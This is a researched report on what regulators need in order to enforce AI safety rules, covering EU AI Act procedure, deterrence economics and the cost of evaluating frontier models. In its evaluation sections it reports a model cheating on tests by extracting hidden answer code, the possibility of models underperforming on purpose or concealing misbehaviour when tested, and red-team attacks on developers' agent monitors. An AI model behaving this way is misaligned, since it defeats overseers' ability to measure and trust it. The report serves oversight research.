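# State technical capacity and the enforcement of AI safety rules

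## What must a state be able to do to enforce AI safety rules?

AI safety rules are legal duties that governments place on companies that build or sell artificial intelligence, to prevent serious harm. The rules may require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report the results truthfully, maintain safeguards and tell the authorities about serious incidents. Much recent lawmaking concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because lawmakers fear these models could help someone mount a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

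An AI safety rule has little force unless someone in government can find a breach, understand it and prove it. This takes legal powers as well as technical capacity, meaning the skilled staff, computing power ("compute"), tools and secure facilities that a public body can use to check technical claims for itself. Frontier AI companies have plenty of compute and many people who can test a model, while public bodies usually have much less of both. This shortage may not be what holds enforcement back, because an authority can also fail if it has no power to punish or if its leaders are unwilling to confront a company.

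The European Union has some of the most far-reaching powers to enforce AI safety rules. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and heavier duties on providers of the strongest ones, which EU law classes as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities take the lead on AI systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

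Several kinds of organisations and officials do the checking. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. An investigator is a police officer, prosecutor, state attorney or regulator's official who establishes what happened in a particular case. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to compel or punish anyone. A third-party auditor is an organisation that checks a company's safety claims and is part of neither the company nor the state.

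### From suspicion to remedy

Enforcement has seven steps. Officials notice a possible breach, obtain documents and access to the model, test the model or reconstruct what happened, determine who was responsible, prove the breach to a legal standard, impose a remedy, and check that the company carried it out.

A hypothetical example shows what these steps require. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion sells a model that can break into industrial control systems with little human help. In its safety report to the AI Office, the developer states that the model solved 12% of a set of cyberattack tasks. It leaves out other runs in which its engineers gave the model better tools and more time per attempt, and the model solved 55% of the same tasks.

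Nothing in the report looks wrong, so someone has to notice that it understates the model's abilities. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and companies that build products on a model can lodge complaints. Here, a security firm that uses the model finds it far more capable than the developer claimed, and complains. An analyst at the office might also have compared the 12% with the scores of similar models and found it oddly low. Noticing such a problem takes people whose job is to read test results, and a way for outsiders to reach them. It takes hardly any compute, since ordinary paid queries to the model are enough to strengthen a suspicion.

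A state must also be able to request the right documents. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described the request for information as the foundation of the whole structure. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports. Lawyers can draft such a request, but they need an engineer to tell them what to ask for. If the office asks for "evaluation results", the developer may simply report the 12% again. If it asks for the logs of every run on the cyberattack tasks, with each run's tool settings and time limits, the developer would have to disclose the 55% or lie about something much easier to check.

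If the documents don't settle the matter, the office can evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, it must first consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for access. Officials can ask to use the model through an API (an interface through which software sends queries), see its source code, obtain its weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), access the infrastructure that hosts it, or inspect and modify its state while it runs. Their access can extend to every level that the developer's own employees have.

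The Commission's decision requesting access must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, and it may set minimum requirements for speed and throughput. Officials therefore need to know fairly precisely what test they will run before they ask, and a regulator without engineers would probably ask for too little. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the officials' queries, because a developer who could read the test questions could train the model to do badly on them or prepare its defence early. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model, so an authority that wants to hold them needs a secure facility with enough specialised chips to run the model there.

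Testing requires the most skill and compute. Officials need a set of realistic tasks, software that lets the model use tools, many repeated attempts, and a way to grade the results. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have failed to elicit it. In the invented case, the officials can easily reproduce the 12% with a simple set-up and conclude that the developer told the truth. Only a team about as good as the developer's own would reach 55%. When records exist, investigators can instead use run logs and version histories to reconstruct which model the engineers tested, when, and who saw the results. Reconstruction requires forensic engineers and storage, but much less compute than fresh testing.

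The European Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. Its regulation requires it to consider their independence, including any contracts they have had with the developer or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it limits the choice of experts because many qualified evaluators have worked for the companies.

Officials must then establish who is responsible. The developer replies that the security firm had modified the model, and that the modification produced the high score. To test this claim, officials must run the original and modified versions side by side. They must also use emails and witnesses to find out whether the developer's managers knew about the 55% when they signed the report. Attribution therefore requires both technical and conventional investigators who can talk to each other.

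To prove the breach, officials need evidence that withstands challenge by the developer's lawyers and experts. Before fining the developer, the Commission must notify it of preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply may run to 50 pages, plus evidentiary annexes, and the developer can hire outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may see nearly the whole file on confidential terms. Those experts will challenge the test's tasks, grading and choice of tools. Officials therefore need records that let an outsider repeat the test, and engineers who can defend it in plain language. They also need a preserved copy of the model, or guaranteed access to one, because developers replace models quickly and cases are slow. The legal time limit is more generous. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step, such as a request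 for documents, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time in court.

Imposing a fine mostly takes lawyers and accountants, but remedies that change or restrict the model itself are harder. Under Article 93, as Christoph described it, the office can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can make a developer's own promises legally binding. When there is a threat of serious damage, the Commission can keep the model off the market before it opens proceedings, based on prima facie evidence of an infringement. Choosing well among these options takes technical judgement. In the invented case, for example, officials must decide whether a filter that blocks hacking requests would be enough.

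If they accept the filter, someone has to check that it works by trying to get around it, and check again after each update. This repeats the testing step, with the same people and more spending on compute, and it is easy to leave out of a budget because the case looks finished by then. The European Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures prove ineffective, if the developer breaks its commitments or if the original decision rested on misleading information, but someone has to discover the problem first.

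### The expected penalty

All this work buys a higher probability that a company which breaks the rules will pay for it. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave the standard account of why that matters. A person commits an offence, on this account, if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the gain from an offence, f for the money value of the punishment, p for the probability of conviction and U for the value that the offender places on an outcome. The expected value of the offence is then

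p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a firm that cares only about average money outcomes, this simplifies to Y − pf. The firm complies when the probability of a penalty times its size (pf) exceeds the gain from the breach (Y).

The invented developer has a turnover of €10 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% is €300 million. If it puts the chance of that fine at 1%, the expected penalty is €3 million. At 50%, it is €150 million. Suppose honest reporting would have delayed the launch and cost €20 million. Under the same law, the developer would gain from lying if it put the chance of the fine below about 7%, and lose if it put the chance higher.

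The AI Act caps fines, which limits how far large fines can make up for rare detection. Becker showed that enormous fines with rare detection are the cheaper policy if offenders are indifferent to risk, since policing costs money and a fine costs society almost nothing. He postulated that the output of police and courts depends on staff, materials and equipment, so raising the chance of punishment always costs more. But at a 1% chance of punishment, deterring a €20 million gain would take a fine of more than €2 billion, which is a fifth of the developer's turnover and far above the Act's ceiling. The Commission therefore has to raise the chance of punishment.

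The formula leaves out a good deal, including attitudes to risk. For offenders who like risk, a rise in the probability deters more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and for those who dislike risk the reverse holds. Becker cited American data on seven felonies in which probability usually had the larger effect, but that finding may not apply to AI companies. A company also acts on its own estimate of p, which could be far off while the AI Office has such a short record. The likely fine is smaller than the maximum, and a company gives less weight to a penalty six years later than to a gain this quarter. However, withdrawal from the European market, lawsuits and lost customers might cost a company more than any fine, and f can include these losses if they can be estimated.

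Two omissions seem more serious. First, a developer that never ran the tasks with better tools doesn't know that its 12% is misleading, and a penalty can't deter a false claim that the developer believes, though it may encourage companies to test harder. Second, the formula counts the company's gain and loss but leaves out the harm to everyone else. Becker's wider theory is about how many offences a society should tolerate, given the cost of preventing them. That is a reasonable way to think about tax evasion, but if a breach could cause mass casualties, a fine afterwards would do little to make up for the harm, and the power to keep a model off the market matters more than the expected penalty.

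### What makes a constraint binding

The probability of a penalty depends on a chain of steps, each of which can fail. Suppose that, of the six steps up to and including the penalty, testing succeeds only one time in twenty and the other five succeed nine times in ten, provided the earlier steps have succeeded. The overall chance of a penalty is then 0.9⁵ × 0.05, or about 3%. If the government perfects the other five steps and leaves testing alone, the chance rises to 5%. If it instead makes testing as reliable as the other steps, the chance rises to 53%. If the developer gains €20 million by breaking the rule and the fine is €300 million, only the improvement in testing deters it, by raising the expected fine above the gain. These figures are invented, but in any chain with one very weak step, improving that step raises the overall chance far more than improving the others.

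A binding constraint on enforcement is the limit whose easing would improve enforcement most, while easing the others would change little. The idea comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to giving poor countries long lists of reforms. They argued that governments have limited administrative and political strength and should use it where it will have the most effect. In their model, an economy has many distortions, and easing any one of them affects welfare both directly and through its effects on the others. They advised reformers to rank distortions by the direct effect alone, because the indirect effects are nearly impossible to work out in advance.

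That ranking can differ from a ranking by size. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, yet gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if nobody wants to invest. Similarly, the gap in compute between a regulator and a frontier developer could be huge and easy to see without being what stops enforcement cases. One constraint can also affect several steps. A shortage of engineers would weaken noticing, testing, proof and the final check at once.

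*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the idea of a binding constraint into a method, and *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) sets out that method's four signs that a constraint is binding.

One sign that a scarce input is limiting enforcement is a high shadow price, which is the value of having one more unit, whether or not anyone actually pays it. Harvard's Growth Lab, which uses the method in its field projects, gives qualified employees as an example of something short in supply and therefore expensive. For enforcement, the shadow price is what an authority would give for one more evaluator or another week on a large computing cluster. Civil-service pay scales make it harder to observe, because salaries can't rise to meet a shortage, which then appears as unfilled posts, slow hiring and large consultancy bills. High industry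 salaries show that companies want evaluators badly, but they are weaker evidence that a regulator needs more of them, since a regulator with no cases to work on could hire ten at that price and enforce nothing more.

Another sign that expertise is the binding constraint is that enforcement outcomes change when expertise does. An authority that doubles its technical staff should complete noticeably more cases, or harder ones, and one that loses its engineers should slow down. This is probably the most persuasive of the four signs when the data exist. Almost no such data exist for AI rules, which is one reason to look at the longer records of cybercrime enforcement. Even there the comparison is messy, because a government that hires investigators has often also just passed a new law and become more enthusiastic about enforcement.

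The way an authority works around a constraint can also help show what it lacks. An authority short of engineers will hire contractors, borrow staff from an AI safety institute, rely on the developer's own test results, or replace a hard technical question with a number that anyone can check. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) predicted something like this under the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the developer shows otherwise. He expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has scarce resources and the threshold gives it a definite cutoff. Companies like a clear cutoff too, so the threshold isn't proof of a shortage. An authority that lacks legal power uses different workarounds, such as negotiating voluntary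 promises or stretching an older law to fit.

The remaining sign is that those who need the scarce thing least do best. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, the World Bank's Ryan Hahn relays Hausmann's illustration that the Sahara has many camels and hardly any hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there. In AI enforcement, the duties that take the least expertise to check are those an official can check by looking, such as whether a developer filed a report and whether it arrived on time. Duties like the one in the invented case take more, because someone must find out whether the report is true. If authorities promptly punish missing reports but never false ones, a lack of expertise may well be the cause. If they punish neither, the trouble more likely lies in the law or in the will to use it.

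Rodrik used the example of camels in a desert to warn that asking successful firms about their main problems can mislead, because they are the ones that coped. Hahn doubted this, arguing that a camel in a desert would still worry about water. Both points apply to enforcement. Officials may well complain about staffing even if they mostly bring simple cases, but their finished cases are a biased sample, and the cases they dropped or never opened would be more informative.

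The method has known weaknesses. Lippolis reports an objection by Aghion and Durlauf that it can't handle a situation where both the supply of something and the demand for it are missing. A new regulator could easily be in that situation, because without engineers it opens no technical cases and so appears not to need engineers. Rodríguez asked why a government should remove one constraint entirely when it could halve two, and the method's inventors often recommend working on several. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, found after more than a decade of practice that a shortage of finance is often hard to disprove. The same must be true of public agencies, where almost any failing can look like the result of a small budget.

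"Lack of expertise" also covers more than one problem. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani distinguish three: a shortage of skilled people, skilled people working in the wrong places, and rules that make hiring costly or risky. If there are too few competent evaluators anywhere, a state has to train them. If they all work for AI companies, secondments or better pay might be enough. Santos and Hani also insist that skills can be identified as the most binding constraint only by comparison with the other candidates.

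### The rival constraints

Besides technical capacity, enforcing AI safety rules depends mainly on legal authority, access, evaluation science and political will. A shortfall in any one of these could make enforcement fail in the invented case, even if the state employed excellent engineers.

Legal authority is the simplest to check, because it is written down. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared the policies of seven countries and the EU, and argued that legal force should be assessed separately from resources and implementation. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for instance, relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Officials there could establish and publish every fact about the 12% and the 55% and still be unable to impose a fine under that law. Conversely,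 a regulator can have strong powers but no staff who understand the subject. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law*, called for authorities that both understand security and can punish, and pointed out that the law sets no professional requirements for the staff of the EU's cybersecurity agency or the US Federal Trade Commission. The EU's AI Act does set some for national authorities. Article 70(3) requires member states to give them enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and cybersecurity, among other subjects, though this duty does not guarantee that the authorities will have those staff.

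Regulators can lack adequate access even where the law grants it. A developer might supply an interface too slow for serious testing, dispute the scope of each request, or keep the relevant records in a country whose courts won't help. The European Commission's regulation forbids technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation, but officials need expertise to recognise such a constraint, so a lack of expertise can look like a lack of access. A practical test is whether the same officials would have found the breach from inside the developer's own systems, which would mean that access was the problem.

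Evaluation science, the stock of reliable methods for measuring what a model can do, is immature in places. In the invented case, two careful teams got 12% and 55% from the same model. A third team might get 70%, and no agreed standard specifies which figure a developer must report. Hiring more staff doesn't solve this problem. If the developer's best people can answer a question that the regulator can't, the regulator lacks staff, compute or access, but if they can't answer it either, the regulator has to wait for more research.

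Political will is the hardest requirement to observe. The nearest precedent in Europe is the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks platforms took the openings seriously as a signal. The lack of fines could reflect caution, politics or the time a complicated case takes. A staff shortage is not the obvious explanation, because the team was larger and more experienced than the AI Office's. For AI, it is harder to separate the effects of political will from those of staffing, because the governments that decide how firmly to enforce a rule also decide how many engineers its regulator can hire.

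## How much staff time and computing does it take to check a frontier model?

The number of engineers a regulator needs depends on how much work it takes to check one model and how often the regulator has to repeat it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Government institutes and independent testers published enough about their evaluations in 2025 and 2026 to allow a rough estimate. Running the model usually costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which most governments can afford, but the people to do the work are harder to find.

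### The work in one evaluation

Evaluators first choose a threat and turn it into something they can measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, advises them to define the ability precisely before running any tests. "Could criminals misuse this model?" is too vague to test, but "Can it take over a small company's network without human help, starting from one employee's laptop?" is testable. Writing such a question takes little time, but the writers must know how real attackers work, and many AI engineers don't. Governments employ people who do, but usually in other departments, so the US government's evaluation centre, CAISI, chairs a taskforce of experts from the security, defence, energy and health agencies, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

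Next come the tasks. Public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) are cheap to obtain, but a model may have seen the answers in training, and the best models may all score near the top. Some governments therefore build private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, which has over 100 technical staff, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives an idea of what new tests cost. It lists $500,000 for the non-profit FAR.AI to develop tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office's consortium, and $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject at Apart Research. Models also outgrow tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite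 on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how long the same tasks would take a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt its tasks and times them. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's researchers put the cost of these human baselines at over $150,000, before bounties and infrastructure. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the longest tasks, which the strongest models now need to be tested on. More compute can't speed up the timing, because someone has to spend a week doing a week-long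 task.

An evaluator's access to a model depends on the developer's goodwill or on the law. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. A regulator with the European Commission's powers doesn't need the developer's consent, but its engineers would still have to set up secure access and debug an unfamiliar interface, as METR does at the start of its evaluations of unreleased models.

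Elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, probably takes the rarest skill. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to match what potential misusers could do. Before the real test, METR tries each model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixes spurious failures.

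Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows how easily testers can miss an ability. Researchers asked Claude to improve on the best attack against weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude answered that nothing easy was left to find. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems because they think them impossible, and Claude then rewrote its set-up to search for new ideas. In about a week it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best against one weakened version. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model couldn't improve on the best attack.

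METR then makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory take a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair. Software scores the runs, language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and several people review whatever is flagged. The evaluators still have to decide what the scores imply outside the test and explain this to officials who have never run an evaluation. Elicitation and the runs need compute, while the other stages depend on people or on access.

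### What the runs cost

Developers charge for model use by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its cyber tasks, and paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. A later AISI analysis used 78 tasks. At the same average, five attempts at each would cost about $3,900.

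Tests in other fields vary more in cost. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Testing one agent (a model with the software that lets it act) on eight benchmarks from the same project costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of over $2,200 for running one model through a software benchmark once, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates $9,500 for a test that requires an agent to replicate 20 research papers. All such figures are rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs on a public leaderboard differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

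Hugging Face's article estimates that repeating Kapoor and Stroebl's whole exercise eight times, to measure reliability properly, would cost about $320,000. Few university groups could pay that, but it is roughly what one or two senior engineers cost for a year. The article also argues that AI safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ability, which seems doubtful for a government at that price.

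But the bill could grow quickly, because a low token limit makes a model look weaker than it is. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The invented developer's 12% and 55% differed for much the same reason.

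AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. If costs rose in proportion to AISI's token limit, a billion-token attempt would cost very roughly $200 to $1,200, and a hundred attempts $20,000 to $120,000. On a health benchmark, though, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

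Hugging Face's article reports that testing only on tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of two to three and a half and still ranks models in nearly the same order. This is useful to a customer choosing between models, but it leaves out the hardest and most dangerous tasks, and a regulator usually wants to know whether a model can do those.

Anthropic's work on HAWK, published in July 2026, suggests what a much deeper search costs. HAWK was a candidate standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, with occasional direction from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage, some 10,000 times the cost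 of AISI's average run. That figure covers only one success, so a regulator that wanted to know how often a model can do this would have to pay for many searches.

Some expensive tests might still be worth paying for. Cottier estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, an attack that costs $100,000 today would cost about $11,000 in a year. Expensive tests therefore give some warning of what many more people will soon be able to afford.

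Expert red-teaming, in which skilled people attack a system to find its weaknesses, requires a different mix of resources. METR reported in March 2026 that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Three to six staff-weeks of work costs little, but few people can do it, and it requires access to the company's internal systems.

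### A 40-person unit

Suppose a government sets up a unit of 40 people. Of these, 22 manage the unit, handle law and security, maintain the computing systems and build new tests. The other 18 evaluate models for 44 weeks a year, which gives 792 staff-weeks. Suppose also that developers release 12 frontier models a year and update each three times, making 36 updates. For comparison, METR published measurements for at least 17 models in the year to May 2026 and listed three recent ones it had not measured.

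A full test covers four kinds of risk. Each kind takes three people three weeks, so all four take 36 staff-weeks. Two people then spend three weeks attacking the safeguards, and the report takes another six staff-weeks, for a total of 48. An update gets a short check, which takes four staff-weeks. The year's 12 full tests and 36 short checks take 720 staff-weeks, which the unit can just manage.

A full check of one model takes 1,600 runs, with 80 tasks for each of four kinds of risk and five attempts at each task. At AISI's average of $10 per run, the computing costs $16,000. Tripling this to allow for elicitation, failed runs and grading gives $48,000. A short check of 400 runs costs $4,000. The annual computing bill is $720,000, compared with perhaps $8 million for staff if each person costs $200,000.

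| What changes | Staff-weeks needed | Share of the 792 available | Cost of running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 720 | 91% | $0.7 million |
| Running the models costs ten times as much | 720 | 91% | $7.2 million |
| A full test takes 60 staff-weeks | 864 | 109% | $0.7 million |
| 16 models and 48 updates | 960 | 121% | $1.0 million |
| A third of updates fail the short check and need a full test | 1,296 | 164% | $1.3 million |
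| Every update gets a full test at once | 2,304 | 291% | $2.3 million |

Whether this unit has enough staff depends on the share of updates that need a full test. It has 72 staff-weeks to spare, enough to fully retest one update a year but not two. If running models cost ten times as much, the unit's budget would nearly double, but it would still have enough staff.

The evidence on how much updates matter is mixed. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed the simulated network The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and never completed a second network, Cooling Tower. A later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. If a regulator could trust such a judgement, it could save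 most of the 48 staff-weeks. It would need a short check good enough to test the claim. Ten attempts at each of AISI's simulated networks would probably have caught the change in Mythos Preview. Risks that evaluators can't test automatically are harder to check this way.

Releases can also come close together, which the annual total doesn't show. OpenAI introduced three models at once in June 2026 (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). Fully testing all three would occupy the unit's 18 evaluators for eight weeks, though the two cheaper models might need only short checks. The number of developers could also rise. Caputo warned that many more companies might reach the frontier if they found ways to advance without ever-larger training runs.

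A regulator could avoid some of this work by assessing companies periodically instead of assessing each model. METR did so in February and March 2026, when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments are much more promising for risks from misaligned models than a report on each model at release. Assessing six companies twice a year would take 12 assessments, however many updates the companies released. But a dangerous update could be in use for months before anyone outside the company examined it.

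### AI tools as substitute staff

AI can already do part of the work of checking a model. CAISI built a replica of an office software suite to test whether attackers can hijack AI agents, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also has a system that invents attacks on models and improves them over many rounds, which replaces some of the red-teamers' labour with compute. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Reviewing a developer's run logs or emails in an enforcement case would be similar work.

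The savings are largest when the result is easy to check. Anthropic's researchers could confirm the HAWK attack by running it. The AES attack was far too slow to run in full. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Neither was an expert in cryptography, so specialists might have been faster. If the 40-person unit ran one deep search per new model and each search produced a result as hard to check as the AES attack, checking would take about 96 staff-weeks a year, more than the unit has to spare.

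Automated grading needs checking too. NAAIMES's guidance says evaluators should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automation can lead them to test abilities that are easy to score automatically. In an enforcement case the developer's experts would ask for that comparison, so a regulator can't skip it to save time.

Even so, the tools would help a good deal. Suppose they halved the 36 staff-weeks that the unit spends testing the four kinds of risk, and checking their output used up a third of the time saved. A full test would then take 36 staff-weeks instead of 48, and the unit could retest six updates a year instead of one. That is still half the number it would need to retest if a third of updates required a full test.

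Another problem is that the regulator may depend on the companies it oversees, because they make the best tools. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses significant amounts of free tokens from them. A regulator can pay for its own tokens, and it should probably avoid using a company's model to grade that same model. It could also run an openly available model on its own computers, with some loss of quality. AISI found that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

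### What money cannot buy

More money would pay for more attempts, longer runs, new tasks and human baselines, but it would not have settled METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the length of task that the model completes half the time, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Tests that are harder to cheat on would reduce the problem, but evaluators would still need an agreed rule for scoring a model that cheats. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to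 emerge".

Evaluators also can't yet say much about how test results carry over to the real world. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore declined to say in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It is building harder networks, which should make its tests more realistic.

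The model was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so its score was a minimum estimate of its ability. Tests are therefore better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than at proving that it lacks one. This makes them much more useful in a case against a developer that understated its model's abilities than to an official who has to certify that a model is safe to release.

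Evaluators find it hardest to establish whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it. It warned that if later models misbehave less, they may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection, and that evaluators can't tell which from pre-release tests without deep access to the developer's internal systems. The European Commission could demand much of that access, but its evaluators would still need a reliable way to recognise concealment, which researchers have yet to develop.

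## What do cybercrime records show about laws that investigators cannot keep up with?

Laws against hacking have a much longer record than AI safety rules. The UK's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and police there and elsewhere have spent decades pursuing hackers who often understand computers better than the police do. Very few of those hackers ever face a court. The records only partly support the view that a technical law is close to worthless without technically skilled police, because many hackers would escape even if every detective had an engineer's skills.

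### Three arrests per thousand complaints

The best-known figure comes from Third Way, an American think tank. Its 2018 report *To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, estimates that about 0.3% of cybercrime incidents in the US lead to an arrest. The report compares this with the FBI's 2016 clearance rates of about 18% for property crime and 46% for violent crime.

Eoyang and colleagues counted incidents using the 298,728 complaints that victims sent to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2016. No agency counts all cybercrime arrests, so they combined figures from several sources. State and local police reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service, which also investigates financial crime, reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI published 105 arrests for computer intrusion in 2014 and 49 in 2015 but nothing for 2016, so they assumed a similar number for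 that year. They gave the total as 871 to 927. The parts add up to 881 to 937, but the arrest rate is about 0.3% either way.

Many victims never report the crime. Eoyang and colleagues assumed that one in six does, so they divided the rate by six and got about 0.05%, or one arrest for every 2,000 incidents. This lower figure depends on their guess about reporting. *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* (Mehta, 2019) cites IC3's own estimate that it hears of 10–12% of incidents, as well as a Gallup poll in which a quarter of American households had experienced cybercrime within a year. The poll result would mean that IC3 hears of about one incident in 90.

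Depending on which arrests and incidents go into it, the rate for 2016 can vary by a factor of several hundred:

| Arrests | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 927 | 298,728 complaints of all kinds | 0.3% |
| 927 | 193,700 complaints that Third Way thought could be serious attempts at a breach | 0.5% |
| 927 | 33,029 complaints of personal data breaches, ransomware and malware | 2.8% |
| About 2,100, if police agencies that send no data made arrests at the same rate | 298,728 complaints of all kinds | 0.7% |
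| 927 | 1.8 million, if one victim in six complains | 0.05% |
| 927 | 27 million, if IC3 hears of one incident in 90 | 0.003% |

The 2.8% is probably the fairest comparison, because most of the arrests were for hacking, while IC3 takes complaints about all internet crime, including goods that buyers paid for and never received. The 0.7% allows for gaps in the arrest data, since by Mehta's account the state and local agencies that reported to the national system covered less than a third of Americans. Counting convictions instead of arrests would lower the rate further, because the FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it built on IC3 complaints.

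None of these rates is comparable with a clearance rate, which is the share of cases in which police arrested and charged at least one person and referred the case for prosecution. Suppose 20 hackers cause 10,000 complaints, and police arrest the five busiest, who caused 6,000 of them. The police have caught 25% of the offenders and solved 60% of the complaints, but arrests divided by complaints gives 0.05%. The ratio can also overstate police success, for example if police arrest ten members of a gang over one attack. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of incidents, because one stolen customer database may harm a million people and produce three complaints, or 3,000.

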